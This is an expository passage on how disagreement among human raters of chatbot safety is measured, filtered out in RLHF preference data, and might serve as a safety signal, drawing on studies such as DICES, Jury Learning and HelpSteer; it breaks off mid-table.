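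A soft label from a small panel can miss disagreement in the population. On a question that divides the population evenly, three raters will be unanimous one time in four, five one time in 16, and ten one time in 512. A soft label also omits who disagreed, so it can't show whether the same raters keep dissenting.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep each rater's judgement. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a separate output layer, or head, for each rater. Training updates each head using only that rater's labels, and updates the shared part using everyone's. The trained model can then predict how each rater would label a text that none of them has seen.

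They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The majority of the 18 predicted votes matched the real majority slightly better than a standard model trained on majority labels did. The F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 59.5 and 57.3 out of 100. The approach did worse than the standard model on four of six emotions in a dataset with 82 raters, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 items. With only the 53 most active raters, it did better on four of six, though the ranges of the scores largely overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree, which could help when individuals have labelled too few items to train their own heads.

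The spread of the predicted votes could serve as a safety signal. If a share h of the heads predicts "hateful", Davani and colleagues measure the spread as h(1 − h), which is 0 when the heads all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The spread averaged 0.049 on posts where the model matched the real majority, about the same as when one head in 18 disagrees with the rest. It averaged 0.170 on posts where the model didn't match, about the same as when four in 18 disagree. The researchers suggest sending posts with a high spread to human moderators.

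That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because "correct" here means matching the vote of about three people, and on a divisive post that vote depends partly on who happened to label it. Any model would be wrong more often on such posts, whether or not its mistakes did harm. Separate heads also aren't essential for finding divisive posts. A simpler model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual disagreement. The heads are more useful for examining whose votes diverge.

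*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose ratings count. Its model learned from 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The model uses a rater's past ratings and stated background, such as gender, race and politics, to predict that person's rating of a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and returns the median of the 100 averages.

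Raters' backgrounds explained only part of the differences in their ratings. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' backgrounds reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual records reduced it to 0.61. A developer who asks for a jury of six women therefore gets six individuals who may disagree. The system also shows how often other juries of the same make-up would have reached a different verdict.

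It can also find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse a verdict. Suppose a safety team picks a jury of five crisis-line workers and seven people with chronic pain to rate the harm of stating the paracetamol dose. If the crisis workers are predicted to give 1.5 on average and the pain patients 0.6, the jury's mean is 0.975, and the response passes under a cut-off of 1. If a crisis worker replaces one of the pain patients, the mean rises to 1.05 and the response fails. A verdict that depends on one juror is a good candidate for extra oversight.

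When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. Random pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% on the others. Some verdicts may have changed because of the model rather than the choice of jury, since the jury model also predicted ordinary panels' judgements better than the standard classifier did.

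### Raters' own views or a written rule

All three methods treat a rating as the rater's own opinion, but many safety raters are supposed to apply a company policy. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should choose between descriptive labelling, which invites raters to give their own views, and prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a rule whether or not they agree with it.

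They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and the disagreements in both groups were over similar posts. Telling raters to follow a rule therefore has little effect if the rule leaves most of the decisions to them.

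When raters disagree under a detailed rule, either some of them misapplied it or the rule is unclear or incomplete. A developer who treated every such disagreement as a conflict of values would make the chatbot abstain because a rule was badly written.

The raters given detailed guidelines came from the same pool as the other groups, so their high kappa doesn't mean that they shared a view of hate speech. To find contested cases, a company with a thorough safety policy would need a separate descriptive round, in which people judge a sample of responses without seeing the policy.

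*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, information that labelling projects usually lose. On the paracetamol question, one rater might cite a rule about giving accurate safety information and another a rule about users at risk. The split would then come from conflicting rules, and the policy writers would have to decide which takes priority. If both cited the same rule but reached opposite verdicts, the problem would more likely be the rule's wording.

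### Contested among whom

Whether an item counts as contested also depends on who rates it. Suppose 90% of crisis-line workers prefer Response B and 90% of people with chronic pain prefer Response A. A pool with equal numbers of each will split 50–50. A pool with four crisis-line workers for every person with chronic pain will favour B by 74% to 26%, and a developer might treat the question as settled even though the two groups disagree just as much.

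Real rater pools are unbalanced too. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues used, the average panel was 74% White. The standard model's error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, and predicting each rater's judgement reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practice, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A pool from one country could miss the disagreement over sexually explicit language.

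Small panels miss rare views even when the pool is balanced. If one person in 20 holds a view, a random panel of ten has a 60% chance of including nobody who holds it. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. One project they describe collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

The format of the question also affects which items raters disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from a preference dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The students scored responses one at a time and also chose between the two responses in each pair. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the items with large disagreements were mostly different, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where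 1 means identical sets. Roughly one item in ten had a large disagreement in each format, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.1. Only two people judged each item, so one careless rating could create or hide a disagreement, and larger panels might show more overlap. Even so, a list of contested items from one format may not carry over to another.

### Preference data and acceptable alternatives

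Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S. and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, extend the perspectivist argument to the preference data used in RLHF. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and they argue that developers should preserve human label variation because it embodies the plurality of human values, even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. They recommend defining the population a dataset should represent, recruiting raters by quota, publishing each rater's judgements and collecting scores as well as comparisons. They point to HelpSteer2, which was first released with only the average of its raters' scores and later added the individual ones.

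The paper contains no new experiment, and its moral argument doesn't establish that preserving disagreement would make a chatbot safer. Its practical requests are easier to defend, because nobody can use data that records only the winning answer to test whether disagreement predicts harm. Outsiders also can't tell whose disagreement a company has measured. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their raters were after 2022.

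Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem in *Hidden Consensus*. Forcing people to choose one answer can create a winner where they would have accepted several. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to questions about local life, with three people judging three responses to each question. They could accept any number of the responses and gave a reason for each decision. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three people, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one response that most of the raters had accepted.

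The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more responses with majority support. The evidence that participants had distinct reasons comes from their written explanations. For example, on a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

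Preference pairs don't record whether raters find either response acceptable. A 5–5 split between Responses A and B could mean that all ten raters would accept either one and merely have a favourite, in which case the chatbot could give either answer rather than abstain. It could also mean that five raters consider A dangerous and five consider B dangerous. Only the second case is a reason for caution. Adding one question per response, "Would this be acceptable?", would distinguish the two cases.

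### Views that should not set the rule

Suppose a rater believes that people who misuse painkillers deserve what happens to them, and so accepts a response that mocks the user. This rater might be careful, consistent and honest about their reasons, and would pass every test for rater error. A developer still shouldn't relax a safety rule to accommodate them. Gordon and colleagues warn that, with their own method, a developer who chooses racist jurors will get a racist model. Chua and colleagues likewise don't claim that every response outside the majority is valid.

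A developer can keep a judgement without acting on it, but using disagreement as a warning gives every dissenter some influence. If one rater in 20 calls any mention of medicine unsafe, a panel of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one such person. Sending every item with a dissenting vote to a reviewer would therefore flag at least 40% of harmless questions about medicine.

Raising the threshold would override that rater, along with dissenters who know something the others don't. Davani and colleagues describe a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and reached different judgements from graduate students. On an ordinary crowdsourcing platform, such people would be few and would be outvoted. A developer can't distinguish them from the rater who objects to all medicine by counting votes, but might be able to by asking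 for their reasons and giving weight to a dissent that identifies a specific risk to the user.

Somebody therefore has to decide which disagreements count, and perspectivism doesn't include a standard for deciding. Majority voting doesn't solve this either, since the outcome depends on who was in the rater pool. A developer could settle some points by rule, such as never mocking a user in distress, and look for disagreement only within those limits. Röttger and colleagues note that a written rule at least lets outsiders see and challenge the belief behind it. For a similar reason, Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish the make-up of their juries, and they warn that a platform might otherwise use a jury to evade blame for its own decisions.

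When the system must give one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling and publish the dissent. For the paracetamol question, the company might decide that the chatbot should state the dose, and record that three of seven careful raters thought the risk of an overdose mattered more. If a user later came to harm after such an answer, investigators would know that raters had foreseen the danger and that the company had chosen to accept it.

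## What raters disagree about, and how much of it concerns safety

The three raters who were outvoted on the paracetamol question were worried about an overdose. Other disagreements arise because some raters dislike bullet points. A system that treats every disagreement as a warning is useful only if a fair share of them concern danger.

### Why preferences diverge

*Diverging Preferences* reports why raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has roughly 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair and either called it a tie or chose the response they thought was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a person's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

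A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverge. This definition is fairly loose, since a pair qualifies if one person strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B. If raters on both sides must have a significant preference, the figures fall to 11% and 15%.

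The researchers then read a random sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on a gift in 356 words or in 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which could mean describing one or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
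| Errors | A mistake that some raters miss or forgive | 14% | 24% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal or another | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Rejecting physical punishment of pets or listing "acceptable" forms | 16% | 0% |
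| Complying or refusing | Helping with a video game about overthrowing the US government, or declining | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset to check the list, and agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

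Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In MultiPref, safety concerns account for 16% of diverging pairs, complying or refusing for 5%, and the manner of refusing for 20%. Since these can overlap, between 20% and 41% of diverging pairs involve at least one of them, or 8% to 16% of all pairs. Of these three causes, only complying or refusing appears in HelpSteer2, in 4% of diverging pairs, or about 1% of all pairs.

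The difference probably comes from the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a collection that Anthropic made for training models to be harmless, and raters can't disagree about a refusal if no prompt asks for anything dubious. The share of disagreement that concerns safety therefore depends on which prompts a dataset includes. The samples are also small, and finding no safety disputes in 100 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Disputes about refusals also don't always concern danger, because raters may agree that the chatbot should decline and disagree only about how sternly.

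Disputes over refusals may be more common among the strongest disagreements. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the spread of raters' scores for a response, and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test set of real user requests. A prompt ranked high if its responses were likely to attract both 1s and 5s. On 21 (42%) of the 50 top-ranked prompts, some AI models complied and others refused. Eight of the 50 were worded unclearly.

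That is ten times the rate among ordinary diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the team looked at responses from five models for each WildBench prompt, which gives more chances to find a refusal than a pair does. The predicted splits also weren't checked against human ratings. Still, the result is a reason for developers to record how strongly raters feel.

### Splits over what counts as unsafe

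Asking raters directly about safety removes most of the disagreement over length and format. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this on an unusually large scale. The team selected two sets of conversations from 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The smaller set has 350 conversations, rated by 123 people in the United States. The team later excluded 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

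DICES contains over 2.5 million ratings, but that figure counts every answer to every sub-question. A person judged a whole conversation about 115,000 times.

The sub-questions affect how much disagreement the dataset contains. In the smaller set, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, and those errors were independent, the rater would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. In the real data, 33% of overall verdicts were "unsafe". Some of those verdicts also had little to do with danger, because one of the questions asks whether the chatbot promoted a brand or celebrity.

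Other disagreements clearly concern something that matters to the raters. In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters found it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that generations of racist violence explain the gap.

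Such large differences between whole racial groups were not typical. Homan and colleagues analysed both DICES sets with a statistical model that separates the effects of the rater, the conversation and the rater's background. Neither race nor gender alone clearly predicted who would say "unsafe", but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so.

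Age had a clearer effect, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption. The lynching example fits the text, since 67% of the oldest group and 55% of the youngest called the reply unsafe.

Individuals differed a good deal within each group. A model using only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation in verdicts. Adding background, the round of data collection and their combinations raised this to 60.4%. The comparison understates the effect of background, because the model's term for each person already includes the effect of that person's background. Even so, the differences within groups mean that a developer can't replace missing ratings with guesses based on demographics.

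Unclear instructions account for some of the rest. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which also traced misread tasks and disputes over changing the subject in this dataset, found that some raters objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, because they thought this invited the user to continue. Safety experts labeled these replies safe, and the policy didn't specify which view was right. The paper also found that college-educated raters tended to call a reply suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with less education did not. That looks more like a disagreement about how cautious a chatbot should be with medical advice, but a clearer rule about home remedies might remove it too.

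### Whether disagreement rises with danger

Even when raters are judging safety, they may disagree most about items that are only mildly risky. The *PluriHarms* ratings allow a partial check of this. Li and colleagues had a language model write the prompts at eleven levels of harm, and these levels correlated at 0.59 with the average human score, so they are a rough but usable scale of danger.

Raters disagreed most from the fourth to the eighth level above harmless, and less near the ends of the scale. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a nurse or from somebody in danger. Almost all raters should agree about a request for help with a murder. On this evidence, disagreement indicates that a request is near the border between acceptable and unacceptable. Disagreement can be low where the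 danger is greatest, so low disagreement should never be read as low risk. It can still be a useful safety signal, since a chatbot should refuse a request that everyone condemns without needing that signal.

The pattern is partly arithmetic. Scores can't go above 100, so raters have less room to disagree about a prompt with an average of 90, where the standard deviation can be at most 30 points, than about one with an average of 50, where it can reach 50. There are also few prompts at the ends of the scale, because the researchers aimed to take only 1% of the 150 prompts, or one or two, from each extreme level.

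Some of the disagreement was predictable from a person's other answers, so it was not all random noise. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when they gave it the group's average scores instead. However, much of that improvement could have come simply from some people scoring everything high and others scoring everything low, which is weak evidence about their values.

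WildGuard, a safety classifier, missed people's scores on these prompts by an average of 40 points when it gave yes-or-no answers, slightly worse than random guessing, which missed by 39. Using its probabilities instead reduced the error to 36. Most of the prompts are borderline, and any verdict of 0 or 100 on a borderline prompt will be far from what most people think.

Trust and safety specialists labelled all 350 conversations in the smaller DICES set, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, or about 105, the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The reverse happened on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues used a much larger panel than any developer normally hires, so adding more raters to a majority vote wouldn't have caught the conversations that only the specialists called unsafe.

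A disagreement signal might have caught some of these conversations. If 40 of the 104 raters dissented from the "safe" majority, a developer would see the split, but if only five did, the raters would seem to agree. The experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so their labels partly reflect the company's policy and aren't an independent measure of harm.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

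Jafari and colleagues make the strongest case that disagreement is greatest where mistakes are most harmful. They wrote messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. The three psychiatrists agreed more on some of the eight qualities than on others:

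| Quality | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every quality had an ICC below 0.40, which counts as poor on the scale the researchers used. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still low for a label used to decide how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

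The ICCs for harm could be low even if the psychiatrists saw similar dangers, because an ICC can be low when scores vary little. On both harm scales 5 is the safest score, and one psychiatrist, Rater C, averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, so this rater saw nearly all the answers as safe. The paper states that higher scores mean more harm and that Rater C therefore saw the most danger. But by the study's own rubric, Rater C was the least worried about harm, though the strictest about empathy and disclaimers.

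The psychiatrists' disagreement varied by topic. Scores lay furthest from their average for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points), supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598), supporting self-harm (0.566) or colluding with delusions (0.564). The distance was below 0.5 for the six other topics, including addiction, eating disorders and ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, though the distance was slightly larger for hallucinations. The pattern by severity was less consistent. The distance was largest for messages about severe problems (0.552), but slightly larger for mild problems (0.512) than for moderate ones (0.497).

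These distances appear to combine all eight qualities, and the psychiatrists disagreed less about harm than about some of the others. Averaged over the four AI models, the distance was about 0.77 points for boundaries and 0.60 for empathy, compared with 0.48 for severity of harm and 0.47 for its likelihood. When psychiatrists disagree widely about an answer to a suicidal user, they could therefore be disagreeing mainly about whether the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI.

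In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist explained their scores. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Rater B cared whether the person would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances, and gave high marks on boundaries only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and recommended professional help. Their scores match these accounts closely. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

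Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that further calibration would not resolve. Part of it may have a simpler explanation in the rubric's wording. The description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and then covers chatbots that overstep into diagnosis. The description of a 4 includes a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that refers the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI partly fits both descriptions. Scoring disclaimers and referrals separately would probably remove much of the negative alpha, even if neither psychiatrist changed their mind. They would still disagree about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but a company can settle that with a rule.

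The interviews are also weaker evidence than the scores, because the researchers already knew where the psychiatrists had disagreed and looked for explanations, which invites justification after the fact. Rater C's scores on boundaries are consistent enough to support the explanation for that disagreement, but the evidence is weaker for the other qualities.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how psychiatrists in general disagree, and all three trained in the United States. Each outlook has only one representative, so nobody can tell whether a rating reflects a clinical philosophy or a personal habit. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't separate steady views from unstable ratings. Jafari and colleagues accept these limits and describe their result as an existence proof, which shows that experts can disagree this much but not that they usually do.

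The invented messages may have increased the disagreement. Psychiatrists normally know a patient's age, history and support at home, but here they had only a single message from a stranger. Rater B described having to imagine the user and pointed out that colleagues might imagine a different one. A longer conversation would remove some of that uncertainty. But chatbots often have to answer a stranger's first message with the same information missing.

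### Agreement when raters apply a rule

Disagreement is lower when raters check an item against one specific rule, but some remains. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used safety rules from AI regulations and official guidance to build test items in 13 language settings. For each setting, ten people whose main language matched the setting judged 80 items with the relevant rule in front of them. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time.

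Agreement with the label depended much more on the kind of item than on the language. It was 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% for disguised requests and 72.6% for chatbot responses written to be borderline. Across the 13 settings, agreement on the borderline responses ranged only from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese.

These percentages probably make agreement look higher than it is. Five AI models supplied the labels, and Zhao and colleagues discarded every item on which fewer than four of the five agreed. This removed the items most likely to divide people before any person saw them.

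Disagreement on the borderline responses is also concentrated on particular items. If each rater independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every response, a majority of ten would match it 89% of the time. The actual majorities matched it on 82.7% of responses. On some responses, at least half of the raters disagreed with the label, which could mean that the AI models mislabelled them or that the rule is disputable. A developer with a limited budget would do well to review those responses first.

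AI raters also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, five language models labelled responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances from the safety dataset BeaverTails, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The paper cites earlier work in which AI raters disagreed less than people do, so people would probably disagree more often on the same responses. A company that switches from one AI judge to another could change a tenth or more of its safety labels without changing its policy.

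### Conditioning the signal on topic and stakes

Among general preference datasets, between 20% and 40% of disagreements in MultiPref concern safety or refusals, compared with about 4% in HelpSteer2. If a developer sent every diverging pair to a safety reviewer, the reviewer would receive about 3,900 pairs from MultiPref, of which 800 to 1,600 would be relevant, and about 2,900 from HelpSteer2, of which roughly 115 would be relevant. A reviewer who reads 24 disagreements about length and layout for every one about safety will soon stop reading carefully.

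One remedy is to select prompts by topic before looking for disagreement. If the developer keeps only prompts about medicines, self-harm, weapons and similar subjects, a disagreement is much more likely to concern something dangerous. But raters may find both responses safe and merely prefer the shorter one, so the developer should also ask them directly about harm, as in DICES.

Topic also affects how much disagreement is normal. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a distance of 0.55 points would be ordinary for an answer about suicide but high for one about ADHD, so a single cut-off would suit neither topic. Comparing each answer with others on the same topic would identify those with unusually high disagreement.

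That comparison alone would give too much weight to trivial subjects, because every topic has its most divisive items. The signal therefore also needs to account for how severe the harm could be. One simple version multiplies the share of raters who see a harm by the harm's severity. Suppose a fatal overdose counts as 100 and an irritating tone as 1. If one rater in ten fears an overdose, the item scores 10. If five in ten dislike the tone, it scores 0.5, even though those raters are much more evenly divided. Raters disagree most when they split evenly, but for safety, a small minority who fear serious harm may deserve attention sooner.

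Filtering by topic would also miss some cases. A filter that checks only the response would miss the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree, which contains no alarming word. One tuned to obvious dangers would miss the case of tea for a cough, which hardly sounds like a medical emergency. People also disagree about the stakes, as the *PluriHarms* scores show, so they would dispute the weights too.

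Disagreement has also not yet been shown to add any information beyond the topic and the average harm rating. A prompt about self-harm with an average score of 60 may deserve a second look whether or not the raters were divided. A developer could run a first test on the smaller DICES set, which has about 100 verdicts per conversation and the experts' rating of how severe the harm was. If conversations on the same topic with the same average verdict are more severe when raters are more divided, disagreement is worth measuring. If not, the developer could get the same warning from the topic and the average, which are cheaper to collect.

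## What RLHF training keeps and discards

To test whether disagreement among raters is a sign of danger, a developer must be able to measure it. Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer Response A, which states the maximum paracetamol dose, and 30% would prefer Response B, which withholds it and gives a crisis line number. The developer can lose that split when hiring raters, cleaning the data, training the reward model or training the chatbot.

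### From raters to training pairs

In most of InstructGPT's data, only one rater labelled each pair. Labelled this way, the paracetamol pair has a 70% chance of getting an A and a 30% chance of getting a B, and the single label doesn't show that people disagree. Across many similar pairs, though, single labels preserve the proportions. If a thousand users ask about doses in different words and one rater judges each pair, raters will prefer stating the dose in about 700 cases. A reward model that treats these pairs as alike can learn the split.

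Majority voting costs more and discards more of the disagreement among raters. If ten raters judge each of the thousand pairs and the developer stores only the winner, stating the dose will win in about 95% of the pairs that aren't tied.

Many developers also delete pairs that divide raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, describes a process that assigns three raters to each pair and discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. A 2–1 vote is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. Three raters would split over the paracetamol question 63% of the time, and the developer would then discard the pair. The other 37% of the time, all three would agree by chance, and the pair would enter the data as unanimous.

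*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how NVIDIA filtered the ratings for its dataset of the same name. Three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. Responses had an average of 3.41 raters, which suggests that about one in five needed the extra raters. The team kept the three closest scores and discarded the sample if even those differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the samples. Counting other quality checks, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all the ratings collected.

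Adding raters and then keeping the closest three scores can hide a split. Suppose three people give a response scores of 5, 5 and 1. Because the scores are so far apart, two more people rate it, giving it 5 and 1. The closest three scores are now 5, 5 and 5, so the response appears to have unanimous praise even though two of the five raters thought it was terrible.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released direct comparisons of the same responses. Raters chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team again kept the three ratings closest to each other, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of pairs because these three ratings spanned more than two points, as −1, 2 and 3 do. It then dropped 22% of the remaining pairs because the rounded average was zero, as it is for −1, −1 and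 1.

Together, these rules remove every visible disagreement about which response is better, so in every pair that reached the reward model, the retained ratings were all on the same side. Ratings on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those averages to zero after rounding. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 and then 0.878 because the team had deleted the ratings and pairs that lowered it.

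NVIDIA kept the same filter for a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. The filter therefore discards both human label variation and rater error. The team also removed any pair that even one rater marked "Neither response is valid", and it had already screened out potentially unsafe prompts and responses. These choices make sense for teaching general helpfulness, but they leave little disagreement about danger to study.

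Other projects filter in similar ways. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers models that handle several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because raters couldn't reach a consensus.

### One score per response

A reward model gives each response a score r. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

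Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. If a rater preferred response w to response l, training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l),

which is small when the preferred response has a much higher score.

Suppose the developer keeps all ten ratings of the paracetamol pair, seven for A and three for B. With d for A's lead over B, the average loss is

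−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d).

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer stores only the majority label, the loss becomes −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows.

| Score gap d | Predicted share preferring A | Loss with all ten labels | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.13 |
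| 4 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.02 |

The gap doesn't grow forever in practice, because the model has to fit other pairs too and developers stop training early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a single pass through the data.

Keeping every label still doesn't distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose two responses differ only in that one says "4 g" and the other "four grams". Raters don't care which is better, so they pick at random and split 50–50. They would also split 50–50 over whether to state a dose or withhold it if half thought withholding it was cruel and half thought stating it could kill someone. The best-fitting score gap is zero for both pairs, and more data of this kind wouldn't separate them.

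The gap between two responses' scores also doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. Wang and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Two good answers can therefore have the same gap as two dangerous ones.

Even if a reward model learns the 70–30 split exactly, a chatbot trained on it usually won't reproduce that split, because reinforcement learning favours the higher-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Training that fully optimises this objective multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(d/β), where d is A's score minus B's. If the chatbot was initially equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, it will give Response B about once in 4,800 answers. With the same starting odds, it would match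 the raters' proportions only if β were 1.

### Borda count and outvoted minorities

The ranking can also differ from what a majority wants. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when ratings depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers a response to one of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. (Under that rule, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.)

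The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, with every pair of responses compared equally often, and a reward model that can assign any scores. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate match its real one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

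Suppose the developer adds Response C, a bare refusal with no crisis line. Six raters in ten want the dose stated and prefer a crisis line to a bare refusal, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other four worry about an overdose and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: states the dose | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
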